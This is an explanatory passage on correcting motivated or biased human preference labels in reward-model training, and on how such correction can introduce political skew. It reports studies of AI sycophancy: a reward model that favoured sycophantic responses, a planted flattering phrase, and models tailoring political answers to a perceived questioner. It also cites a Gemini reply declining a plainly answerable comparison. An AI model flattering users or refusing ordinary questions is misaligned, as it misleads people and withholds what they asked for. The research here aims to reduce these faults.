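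Horter and colleagues tested their formula, β = logistic(k(θ − D)), on questions designed to trigger cognitive biases. In a famous example, the Linda problem, people read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. They then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the feminist bank teller, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

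The larger of the researchers' two datasets had about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They reduced each question to two answers, the right one and the one a biased person would give. They then made up the labels, usually marking the biased answer as better three times as often as the right one. They used a small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to judge which answer was more biased. D was the probability it gave that the answer marked as better was the more biased one. The researchers trained a reward model on the labels with the resulting values of β, then used it to train a language model by reinforcement learning.

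Before any of this training, the language model answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly. Afterwards, the results were:

| Biased labels per sound label | β = 1 for every label | β set by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels for each sound one, ordinary training left the model with almost no right answers, because reinforcement learning taught it to give the majority's answer nearly every time rather than 75% of the time. Setting β to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 for every label did no better, since the majority's answer still scored higher. The formula also helped on the smaller dataset, where it reached 49.2% accuracy and the fixed values of β reached about 10%, but that test had only 21 questions.

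The gains depended on how often the detector recognized a bias. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases it recognized more than 85% of the time, and by at most one point for the four it recognized less than 55% of the time.

### An experiment with an answer key

No person gave any of these labels, and every question had a known right answer, so the experiment did not test contested values. It had no equivalent of the rater who picks the confident no (A) over the mixed evidence (B) because they value A's emphasis, since the gambler's fallacy is a reasoning error rather than a preference about tone.

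Because the questions had known answers, it is also hard to say what the model learned from the labels. When one of two answers is right and the other is biased, identifying the biased answer is the same as answering the question. The detector in effect supplied the right answers, and the formula removed the influence of labels that disagreed with them. Horter and colleagues did not compare their method with discarding the labels and training on the detector's choices, which might have worked about as well.

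They also used known answers to tune the method. They chose k and θ to maximize accuracy on a separate set of questions, and used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find where the detector was systematically wrong so that they could reverse its scores. For questions about the minimum wage, a developer would have no agreed answers for checking whether the detector's scores should be reversed.

Horter and colleagues tested the effect of an unreliable detector by adding random noise to its scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. They found that the resulting values of β still helped more than they harmed, but they only recalculated β and did not retrain the models. Random noise is also a mild test, because the errors it causes don't all favor the same answer.

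### Lowering β or lowering the weight

Horter and colleagues sometimes call β a weight, but lowering β is different from multiplying a label's contribution to the training loss by a small number. Let Δ be the score of the response the rater chose minus the score of the one they rejected. The label's loss is −log logistic(βΔ), and training on it pushes Δ upward with a force of

β(1 − logistic(βΔ))

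If the developer instead leaves β at 1 and multiplies the loss by a weight w, the force is w(1 − logistic(Δ)).

| Score gap Δ | Trusted label (β = 1) | Suspect label, β = 0.1 | Suspect label, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.060 | 0.098 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.040 | 0.002 |

When the two responses have the same score, giving a label a weight of 0.1 or a β of 0.1 reduces its push on the scores to a tenth of a trusted label's. Once the chosen response is 4 ahead, a trusted label barely pushes the scores further apart, but the label with β = 0.1 pushes more than twice as hard as the trusted one. A low β means that the rater hardly responds to differences in value, so only a huge difference would explain the rater's choice. A low weight doesn't change how large a difference is needed to explain the choice.

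The choice between a lower β and a lower weight matters most when the detector flags every rater. In the earlier example of three raters who pick A and one who picks B, a β of 0.1 for all four raised A's lead from 1.1 to 11, while a weight of 0.1 would leave it at 1.1. The choice matters less when the detector flags only the three raters who picked A. B then leads by 1.6 with the lower β and by 1.2 with the lower weight. On a contested question, a detector may well flag raters on both sides, so a lower weight would be the safer choice.

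Horter and colleagues put β inside the logistic function, according to their appendix, but their settings made its position fairly unimportant. On the larger dataset, k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so β was 0.95 for a label with D = 0.3, 0.05 for one with D = 0.5 and 0.002 for one with D = 0.6. A label with a β of 0.002 has almost no influence whether β is inside or outside the function. The formula worked much like a cutoff, so the experiment is better evidence about discarding labels than about partly discounting them.

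### Estimating which raters to trust

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) multiply the loss by a weight, using labels from real people. Their datasets include MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. They assume that each pair has a true preference. They guess these preferences from the labels, estimate how often each rater reports them correctly, use those estimates to improve the guesses, and repeat until the results settle.

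The method then drops every pair for which a tie is the most likely true preference. Each remaining pair gets a weight of

½(tanh(s/λ) + 1)

The score s measures agreement among the raters, counting reliable raters more, and runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. The parameter λ controls how fast the weight rises with s. Since s is never negative, no weight falls below 0.5. With λ at 1, the weights run from 0.50 to 0.88, so an evenly split pair keeps more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

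Most of the treatment therefore happens before the weighting. The share of pairs dropped as ties rose from 12% under simple voting to 29%. The table shows how often a small Llama model beat older versions of GPT-4 on two benchmarks after different treatments. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for answer length.

| Treatment of labels | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Simple voting | 35.6% | 43.7% |
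| Drop the least confident labels | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Estimate reliability, no weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Estimate reliability and add weights | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Weights without the reliability estimates gave no clear gain (35.8% and 42.5%). The improvements are modest, and the full method slightly lowered another model's Arena-Hard score. Still, the results are evidence that treating real labels can improve general quality.

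The experiment is weak evidence about motivated labels. The method treats raters as reliable if they tend to report the preference it infers from everyone's labels, so a hope that most raters share would count as the truth. The benchmarks also don't separately measure whether a model corrects a user's false belief.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) models the rater's knowledge and judgment instead of agreement with others. It adjusts the choice formula by how well a rater's feedback is likely to match what the rater really values. According to Horter and colleagues, the paper estimates this match from signals such as clicks and time spent, or from a model's prediction of how hard the comparison is. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave factuality more weight than existing methods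 did.

This approach can judge a label's reliability without looking at which response the rater chose. It therefore avoids judging raters by their verdicts, which Rawls ruled out. Horter and colleagues object that it discounts everyone who faces a difficult question, including those who avoid the bias. On their smaller dataset, accuracy was 9.4% when they based β only on the question and 54.6% when they based it only on the chosen answer.

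However, that comparison does not fairly test Singhal and colleagues' idea, because each question had three biased labels and one sound one. If β depends only on the question, all four labels get the same β, so the biased majority always determines the result. In an ordinary dataset, discounting the hard questions could let a reward model learn from the easy ones that raters tend to prefer accurate answers, then apply this to the hard ones. The approach would be less useful if raters are hopeful on easy questions too.

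A developer can also choose weights without any theory about raters. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates how giving more weight to each training pair would change a reward model's errors on a benchmark, then calculates one weight per pair to shift those errors in the desired direction. The benchmark replaces the bias detector, so someone still has to decide which benchmark answers are right.

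### Giving the bias a direction

A lower β describes a rater who chooses more randomly. The hopeful rater isn't especially random. Hope pulls this rater toward A, and a model can represent that pull with an extra term:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B) + γz)

Here z is 1 if A is closer to what the rater already believed, −1 if B is closer, and 0 if neither is. The training data determine γ, the strength of the pull toward raters' own beliefs. The developer then trains the assistant on only the scores r, which leave out that pull.

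Suppose every rater values B above A by 0.6, and belief pulls supporters of the minimum wage toward A by 1.2 and opponents toward B by the same amount. Supporters then pick A 65% of the time and opponents 14%. If 80 of 100 raters are supporters, A wins 54% of comparisons and ordinary training puts it ahead by 0.18. Lowering β to 0.1 for everyone increases A's lead to 1.8. A model with the extra term can recover B's true lead of 0.6 for any mix of supporters and opponents, given enough labels from both.

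Chatbot Arena provides a precedent. It ranks models by fitting the choice formula to users' votes, but users tend to reward long, elaborately formatted answers. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) added terms to the formula for differences in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold phrases. Length had by far the largest effect. After this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

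Deciding whether a response fits a rater's beliefs requires judgment, unlike counting headers. Classifying tone also requires judgment, and Arena, the organization behind the rankings, later had a language model do this for each response and added tone to the formula. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. A developer could likewise use a language model to compare each response with beliefs the rater had reported beforehand.

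Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational. Longer answers may win partly because they contain better reasoning, and controlling for length would then remove some of the credit for quality. A term for belief agreement has the same problem, because when the rater's belief is true, the response that agrees with it is also more accurate. Supporters may also pick A more often because they value its emphasis on low-paid workers, in which case γ would reflect that value as well as hope. Adding a separate term for accuracy, based on independent fact-checking, would address the problem of true beliefs but would not separate hope from values, since people who share a political belief often share values too.

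*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that scores responses on a written list of behaviors, including sycophancy. The researchers fitted the model to preferences that an AI model, Gemma, had expressed while following Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted coefficient for it was positive, so the reward model would have encouraged it. Because the coefficient was explicit, the researchers could see the problem and penalize sycophancy instead. They also fitted a version in which no undesirable behavior could have a positive coefficient.

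To test the penalty, they had models rate the same text after a user said they liked it and after a user said they disliked it. Training with the penalty on poems and mathematical solutions reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models, and the improvement carried over to arguments. This is better evidence for a directional term than the chatbot rankings, which did not involve training a model. But the term concerns agreement with the user, and the preferences came from an AI model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can isolate a human rater's hopes.

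*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) deliberately introduces a bias by adding the phrase "Yes, you are right" to some training responses, then tests whether a reward model favors flattering but wrong answers. Its method reduced the phrase's influence compared with a standard reward model. A fixed phrase is much easier to target than a labeler's wishes, which can influence labels on responses that have no wording in common.

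Developers may also be able to model the rater's false belief rather than the bias it creates in the label. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes this for evaluators who misunderstand what an AI system has done. In the minimum wage example, a developer who knew that the hopeful rater believed A to be accurate could treat the label as evidence that the rater wants accurate answers, which would be a better use of the label than discounting it. The paper also works out when the evaluator's values remain ambiguous even with a model of their beliefs.

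### Predicting each rater separately

A developer can preserve labels in training by building a model that predicts how each rater would respond. Some of these models share most of their structure across raters but produce a separate output for each person. Others rely on similarities between people's past ratings. Both kinds record who holds which view, unlike distributional preference learning, which estimates only how widely views vary.

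Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. For each rater, they calculated how often other people gave a different answer to the same text, then compared this with how well the algorithms predicted the rater's remaining answers. Within a dataset, each standard deviation of additional disagreement was associated with a squared error 0.025 higher, with ratings scaled from 0 to 1. On a 100-point scale, this would raise a typical error of about 20 points to about 25.

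The number of answers a rater had given made no significant difference. Collecting more labels from dissenters may therefore not be enough to represent them as well as everyone else, although the study is correlational and did not test the effect of adding labels.

Some of the extra error may be unavoidable, because people who answer carelessly disagree with others more and are harder to predict. The study did not separate them from people with firm but unusual opinions. If the pattern holds for firm opinions, preserving labels could favor the larger camp. Of the 100 raters in the earlier example, those who chose the confident no (A) disagree with the others least often. A model might then reproduce the hopes of minimum wage supporters more accurately than the hopes of opponents or the judgments of people who followed the evidence.

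Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that developers who want better predictions could write guidelines that lead raters to agree more. That seems sensible for questions of fact, but for questions of values it would improve predictions by reducing the variation that the developers wanted to preserve. They measured only how well algorithms predict ratings, so their study doesn't show how an assistant trained on those predictions would answer a user.

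### Whether language models can recognize motive

Horter and colleagues' method needs a detector that can recognize bias, and motivated reasoning is harder to recognize than the gambler's fallacy. Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested a related ability in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* by giving ten language models the materials from four political experiments, which had 8,558 participants in total. In one of those experiments, people were more likely to follow their party's position on an energy law if they expected to have to justify their party affiliation.

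The models did not reproduce the human pattern. The researchers compared how people's and models' support for a policy changed across the conditions of each experiment, using a correlation that equals 1 when both rank the conditions identically. The highest correlation for any model in any experiment was 0.53, and several were negative. Asking for reasons or giving the models demographic profiles did not change the overall result.

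The study is only indirect evidence about detectors, because a model can recognize motivated reasoning in people without reasoning that way itself. Its findings about argument ratings are more relevant. In the experiments that measured both, people's opinions of a policy closely followed their ratings of the arguments for and against it, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.90. The models' correlations were lower, from 0.38 to 0.77 in one experiment and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the other. A detector that is inconsistent about the strength of arguments may have trouble telling a rater who found A persuasive from one who wanted to be persuaded.

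Only three of the ten models gave enough answers to include in all four experiments. The others sometimes gave no opinion, and how often depended on the information in the prompt. If a detector also gave no answer to some political prompts, a developer would have no bias scores for many of the labels where motive matters most.

*MotiveBench* (2025) tests more directly whether models understand why people act. Models with 6 to 13 billion parameters often gave superficial answers, while the largest models did much better. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which scored the labels in Horter and colleagues' larger experiment, is in the weaker group. A stronger model might recognize motives more reliably, and Pate and colleagues did not test the leading models of 2026.

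Even a very capable detector can't tell hope from values if it sees only the prompt, the two responses and the choice. To test whether raters' explanations of their choices would help, researchers could collect them while randomly varying which party gets credit for the wage rise. They could then hide the party from the detector and check whether it gives higher bias scores to explanations from the group with more reason to hope. If motivated reasoners are as sincere as Kunda thinks, the two groups' explanations may look much the same.

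## How correction can carry political skew into a model

If a bias detector detects motivated labels more easily on one side of an issue, correcting the labels it flags can leave the data more skewed. Skew can also come from the mix of raters, or from the facts a developer uses as the standard to correct their labels. Skew can arise without anyone intending to favor a party.

### One-sided correction in the minimum wage case

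In the earlier example, supporters of the wage rise pick the confident no (A) over the mixed evidence (B) 65% of the time, while opponents do so 14% of the time. Hope pulls the two groups equally hard in opposite directions. Without it, both would pick A 35% of the time, so a correction should aim for that figure. The table shows how often A would win in three pools of raters.

| Supporters / opponents | No correction | Only opponents corrected | Only supporters corrected | Both corrected |
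|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 39% | 50% | 25% | 35% |
| 70 / 30 | 49% | 56% | 29% | 35% |
| 90 / 10 | 60% | 62% | 33% | 35% |

Balancing the pool brings the rate nearly to 35%, but not all the way, because the same pull raises supporters' rate by 29 points and lowers opponents' by only 21. A developer who knew each rater's side could instead average the two groups' log-odds, 0.6 and −1.8, to get −0.6, or 35%. This works only if the pull is equally strong on both sides.

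Correcting only the opponents moves the balanced pool from 39% to 50%, so the error grows from 4 points to 15. Yet each correction is accurate, since it replaces an opponent's label with what that opponent would have said without the pull. A developer who checked the corrected labels one by one would find nothing wrong, because the error comes from the supporters' labels that the detector missed.

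The detector can do harm even if it corrects some supporters. If it corrects 80% of opponents, it must also correct about 58% of supporters to avoid making the balanced pool worse.

Training can then magnify the error. In the 70/30 pool, B leads by 0.02 before any correction, and A leads by 0.23 after correcting only the opponents' labels. Under the amplification formula with a training pressure of 5, a model that gave answer A 40% of the time before training would give it 37% of the time after training on the uncorrected labels and 68% of the time after training on the corrected ones.

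A mistaken standard of fact causes a different problem. Suppose fact-checkers wrongly conclude that the research slightly favors A, and every rater's factual term becomes 0.2 instead of −1.0. Even if the developer removes the pull from both groups perfectly, everyone will pick A 65% of the time. Supporters and opponents now agree, so a check for partisan differences would find none.

### Detectors that respond to party names

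Detecting a motivated label requires identifying which answer the rater hopes for. A detector therefore needs information about the rater's politics or the party behind a policy, and this information can change how the detector interprets the text.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated an earlier experiment that had used human coders. In that experiment, ten people read 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos and classified each as positive, negative or neutral. Some versions named one of four parties as the source, and others named none. The coders rated statements more positively when they thought the Greens had written them, and more negatively when they thought the far-right Freedom Party had. The names of the two centrist parties made no difference.

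Four language models from OpenAI and Meta shifted in the same directions as the human coders, but further. In an analysis like the one used for the coders, naming the Greens raised the models' chance of giving a positive label by 46 percentage points, compared with 22 for the coders. A more conservative analysis estimated the models' shift at 14 points. It also found that naming the center-left Social Democrats, which had not affected the coders, raised the models' positive labels by 7 points, and that naming the Freedom Party raised their negative labels by 17 points.

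A party's name can legitimately help a model interpret a vague statement. One statement promised "a modern and objective immigration policy", which probably means something different from each party. But knowing which party backs a wage rise doesn't help determine whether Response A overstates the research. A developer could have one model assess the responses without seeing party names, then use the rater's politics only in a separate calculation of motive. Newer models may respond less to party names than these four did.

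The direction of a detector's skew is hard to predict. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models identified 19.2% of "Far Left" content but only 2.0% of "Far Right" content. If a detector had the same weakness, it might correct supporters of the minimum wage more often than opponents. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) compared three models on six labeling tasks. Some avoided harmful labels and others overused them, but all three moved strong political judgments toward neutral.

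*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) found that, on strongly partisan news topics, people and models agreed on which way an article's sentiment shifted its perceived ideology. But models given no examples or extra training overstated the size of the shift. Agreement on which side a text favors is therefore not enough for a correction that depends on the amount of bias.

Using several models as judges doesn't remove the need for human checks. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average political rating from three model judges correlated at 0.63 with the average from three people on 100 responses. This was a demanding test because the responses came from the condition in which the model judges agreed least.

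### Training on facts can still produce a political lean

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* that training a reward model on plain facts, which a developer might do to avoid partisan raters and detectors, can also produce a political lean.

The researchers used four datasets of true and false answers or statements. One drew on encyclopedia facts, one on science questions, and one on questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. The fourth contained 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. On each dataset, they trained reward models of three sizes from the Pythia family of language models. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pair giving a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic.

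Left-leaning statements received the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and the lean was usually greater in larger models. Three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data also scored the left-leaning statements higher. The lean was again greater in the larger models, but these three also differed in their data and training methods.

Openly political examples in the factual datasets are unlikely to explain the result. Before training, the researchers searched the datasets for political keywords, read the matches and removed the political material they found. About 2% of the dataset on common falsehoods concerned politics, as did less than 1% of each of the others, including 35 science questions about climate change. A check with a language model also found little political content.

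The political lean could also come from writing style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, for example, a reward model might learn to penalize the word. To test this, the researchers trained simple models that used only sequences of up to three words. These models showed a similar lean on the dataset written by language models, so style may explain that part of the result. They showed no clear match on the other three datasets.

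The political statements could also be responsible, because GPT-3.5 wrote all of them. It may have expressed left-leaning views in a more agreeable or more factual tone. The researchers checked that the statements took the intended sides but acknowledge they can't rule out a systematic difference in style. Testing the same reward models on statements written by committed partisans would help check this explanation.

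The lean also varied by topic. In the paper's regression, reward models trained on facts scored left-leaning statements about labor unions 0.23 higher than right-leaning ones, but scored right-leaning statements about the death penalty 0.15 higher. On the minimum wage, left-leaning statements scored only about 0.01 higher. A developer therefore can't use the average lean to predict how training on facts will affect a particular question.

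### Skew that starts before the labels

Part of the lean may come from the language model that developers turn into a reward model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love" and "family".

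The researchers then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with the same preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two groups narrowed early in training but did not disappear. Offsetting it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then a gap remained between each of them and a model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Since the Llama and Gemma models learned from the same labels, the labels can't explain the difference between them.

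This experiment did not test left-right politics, but Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) found a political imbalance in language models' training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, they used language models to classify samples of training documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training data | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
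|---|---|
| Four collections used for pretraining | 1.66 to 2.55 |
| OLMo 3's sample instructions and replies | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3's preference data | 4.46 |

The great majority of documents were neutral, including more than 97% of those used after pretraining. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the training data correlated at 0.88 with those the models expressed. Most models already showed this relationship before fine-tuning. The study can't establish that the documents caused the models' views. Its figures also depend on a classifier that missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in tests, so the real imbalance may be larger.

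Pythia's developers pretrained it on the Pile, the collection with the ratio of 2.55, so all 12 reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained on facts started from language models that had learned from this text. An inherited political lean would help explain why four unrelated sets of facts usually had the same effect. Researchers could test this by training on the same facts but starting from language models with different pretraining data, as Christian and colleagues did with preferences.

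A developer who assumes that a model's political lean always comes from its raters could introduce a new skew. Suppose that a reward model favors left-leaning answers because of its pretraining, while the labels are sound. Shifting the labels to the right might make the average score look balanced, but it would penalize left-leaning answers even where careful raters had preferred them for good reasons. Measuring the model's lean before and after it learns from the labels would show how much the labels changed it.

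### How users of both parties perceive the result

Developers also need a way to tell whether a correction has made the final assistant more partisan, and one option is to ask the public. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 Americans about answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans both thought that nearly all the models favored Democratic views. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, users perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived lean, especially among Republicans.

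In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round that covered models available by late summer 2025. Among the major models, people rated only Google's Gemini as roughly neutral. They rated Grok as the most left-leaning, although its owner, Elon Musk, had promised to make it politically neutral. Republicans perceived more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also perceived it in three of the five major models.

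These results are hard to dismiss as one party's complaints, but they measure perception, and most of the questions had no right answer. An answer about the minimum wage could seem slanted to people in both parties and still describe the research correctly. Hall separates neutrality from truth for this reason. He cites an early 2024 reply in which Gemini declined to say whether Musk posting memes or Hitler had harmed society more.

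In the later round, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers as higher in quality. This suggests that raters don't always reward their own side, which is encouraging for developers who collect preference labels. But if the same people judged both slant and quality, some may have called an answer unslanted because they agreed with it.

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) shows that a model's answers to standard political questionnaires, which developers could use instead, depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans tend to disagree, and compared each model's answers with those of voters. By default, the models were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of these questions. The figure fell to 14–43% when the person asking claimed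 to be a conservative Republican, and rose to 85–93% when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

The shift to the left may have been smaller because the models had little room to move further in that direction. The wording, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", could also have led some models to answer as a conservative would. But the models seemed to make assumptions about the person asking even when the prompt included no information about that person. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the person, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. The models also picked the answer Democrats favor as the one the person wanted 75% of the time.

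This makes the effect of corrected labels harder to test. If the correction makes a model less sycophantic, the model may stop adjusting its answers to suit an imagined academic, and its score on a political questionnaire may move to the right. A developer could mistake this for a change in political lean. Asking each question under several stated identities, before and after the correction, would help to separate the two effects.

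### Whether the facts lean too

A correction that favors one side isn't necessarily biased, because the facts may favor that side. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a model trained to be honest and harmless inevitably leans left. In his view, honest models reject climate denial and false claims about vaccines, which are more common on the far right, and training for harmlessness emphasizes fairness and avoiding harm, which liberals tend to prioritize, over loyalty, authority and tradition.

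Hagendorff's point about values doesn't justify correcting anyone's factual beliefs, since a rater who puts tradition above fairness hasn't made a factual error. He also cites average differences in how liberals and conservatives reason, but we can't tell from a group average whether a particular rater's label is right.

His factual argument is stronger where the evidence is overwhelming. It is less convincing as an explanation of the results from Fulay and colleagues, which he cites in support. Many of their paired statements are about what governments should do, so neither statement in a pair is true or false. If scientific consensus caused the lean, we would expect the lean to be largest on climate change. In the reward models trained on facts, left-leaning statements scored higher by 0.07 on climate change, compared with 0.10 on immigration and 0.23 on labor unions.

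Still, a fair detector will flag one side more often if that side makes more errors, so counting flags doesn't reveal whether the detector is skewed. Suppose it flags 20 of 100 labels from supporters of the minimum wage and 35 of 100 from opponents. Two very different detectors could produce these totals:

| | Distorted labels | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
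| Even-handed detector, supporters | 20 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Even-handed detector, opponents | 40 | 32 | 3 | 35 |
| Skewed detector, supporters | 20 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Skewed detector, opponents | 20 | 18 | 17 | 35 |

The even-handed detector catches 80% of the distorted labels and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones in both groups. The skewed detector catches 60% of supporters' distorted labels and 90% of opponents', and wrongly flags more than twice as many of the opponents' sound labels. A developer needs cases with known right answers to tell these detectors apart.

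Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, assembled such cases to test language models' answers. They started with 10,490 published findings from leading economics and finance journals, each stating how one thing affected another, and identified those on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. In 878 of these, the published result matched one side's expectation. The evidence in this collection leaned toward the intervention side, which it favored in 57.7% of cases, compared with 42.3% for the market side.

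The researchers described the setting of each study to 20 models and asked them to predict the result. Seventeen models were more accurate when the evidence favored intervention than when it favored markets. The other three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, were slightly more accurate when it favored markets. Commercial models averaged 72.5% on the pro-intervention cases and 64.1% on the pro-market ones, while open models averaged 66.1% and 51.9%. Matching the cases for difficulty hardly changed the overall gap.

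The gap alone doesn't prove that the models favor intervention more than the evidence does. Suppose a model knows the answer in 37% of cases and guesses in the rest, choosing the intervention side 57% of the time because published results usually favor it. If each question had only two possible answers, the model would score about 73% when the evidence favored intervention and 64% when it favored markets, almost exactly the average for commercial models. This comparison is rough because the real test allowed four answers. Among the models' predictions that matched one of the two sides, 59.5% favored intervention, close to the 57.7% in the published results.

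Published results may also differ from the full truth, since journals don't publish every finding. The models could also have memorized some of the studies. Even so, a detector that relies on the usual finding will treat some raters unfairly. One that treated little or no job loss as the normal result of minimum wage studies could flag a rater who correctly reported the losses Lise and Nath found in Minneapolis.

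A better test would give the detector the evidence, so it doesn't have to guess. The developer could write pairs of cases about an imaginary city that differ only in what a well-run study found. In one, the study found that the wage rise reduced employment, but some labels record no effect. In the other, it found no effect, but the same number of labels record a reduction. A detector that follows the evidence should catch both kinds of error equally often and wrongly flag sound labels at the same rate in both cases. If it doesn't, the difference can't be due to a real asymmetry in the facts, because the developer made the cases symmetrical.

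Running the same cases without the study would show how much the detector relies on prior assumptions about what is true. If its errors are lopsided only without the study, the developer can fix much of the problem by supplying evidence for each label. If they are lopsided even with the study, the developer needs a different detector. The same test would work for human fact-checkers.

A related test can show whether a detector treats some values differently from others. The developer could write two equally accurate answers, one focused on low-paid workers and the other on small employers. Preferring either answer would not be a factual error, so a detector of factual distortion should flag neither preference. If it more often flags raters who prefer the answer about employers, it is penalizing their values, regardless of the research findings on jobs.

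## Paternalism and who may call a judgment distorted

A developer who uses an even-handed detector still overrules people. The developer has to decide that a minimum wage supporter chose the confident no (A) over the answer that the evidence is mixed (B) because they hoped A was true, and that this diagnosis should count for more than the rater's choice. Whether the developer is entitled to decide this depends partly on what the rater was asked to do.

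### Three roles for a rater

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that raters can play three roles in training, and that developers rarely say which one they have in mind.

In the role he calls extension, raters apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. A label is right if the designers would have picked the same response, so they can overrule it freely, and the rater's motive hardly matters. They may change the hopeful rater's A to B, or a careful rater's B to A. If the designers themselves hope that the wage rise led to no job losses, nothing in this role corrects for that.

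Raters can also supply evidence. They may know or notice things the designers don't, and ignoring them would then be irrational, but their labels deserve only as much weight as their reliability justifies. Coyne distinguishes evidence about facts from evidence about what a community believes or prefers. The distinction matters for motivated labels because hope makes a label worse evidence of whether the rise cost jobs, but if the developer wants to know whether people in Minneapolis would find an answer insulting, a partisan reaction is part of what is being measured, and removing it would falsify the result.

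When a developer treats raters as an authority, their choices give it a reason to act because of who the raters are, whether or not they are right. The developer then has almost as little room to discard labels motivated by hope or loyalty as election officials have to discard ballots cast for those reasons. Some limits remain, since Coyne requires that a verdict about harm, for example, still be a reasonable view of what harm is.

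But raters don't have authority just because they are raters. Coyne thinks a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the company has agreed to be bound by their decisions. Few pools of paid crowdworkers meet either condition, so a developer can't defend keeping motivated labels from an ordinary pool by claiming that its raters speak for the public.

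Common quality checks also suit some rater roles and not others. Comparing raters' answers with the designers' own makes sense when raters serve as an extension of the designers. Measuring how often raters agree makes sense for that role, or when raters provide factual evidence, but not when they act as a legislature, whose members are supposed to disagree. If a company recruits a representative panel and then drops the outliers, the panel is no longer representative.

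Coyne is most worried about companies that advertise one role and use another. He compares this to "agency laundering", in which an organization seems to hand responsibility to others while keeping control. Hidden label correction would be a clear case. Suppose a company announces that 10,000 people's preferences shaped its assistant, without mentioning that a detector reversed 2,000 of them. The public would hold the raters partly responsible for choices they did not make.

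### Splitting the question

Coyne recommends that developers divide annotation into dimensions and choose the raters' role in each. In the minimum wage example, raters could provide evidence about accuracy. On tone, they could follow the company's guidelines, since Coyne thinks a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. A representative panel could decide how to weigh higher pay for most low-paid workers against lost jobs for some. The developer could then correct the accuracy judgments for the influence of raters' hopes and leave the panel's decision unchanged.

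The division can be hard to make, as one of Coyne's own examples shows. He asks whether an assistant should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He accepts that there is a fact of the matter, but assigns the question to authority because refusing raises issues of democratic legitimacy. A panel could then vote for refusal because many of its members dislike the true answer. The motive that the developer had kept out of the factual question would then influence whether the assistant answers it. Similarly, raters who can't make an assistant deny that the wage rise cost jobs could vote that it should never bring up job losses.

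A developer could reduce this problem by letting the panel decide how much an assistant volunteers on a subject, while requiring the assistant to answer direct factual questions truthfully. The panel would lose some of its authority, and someone outside it would have to decide where that authority ends.

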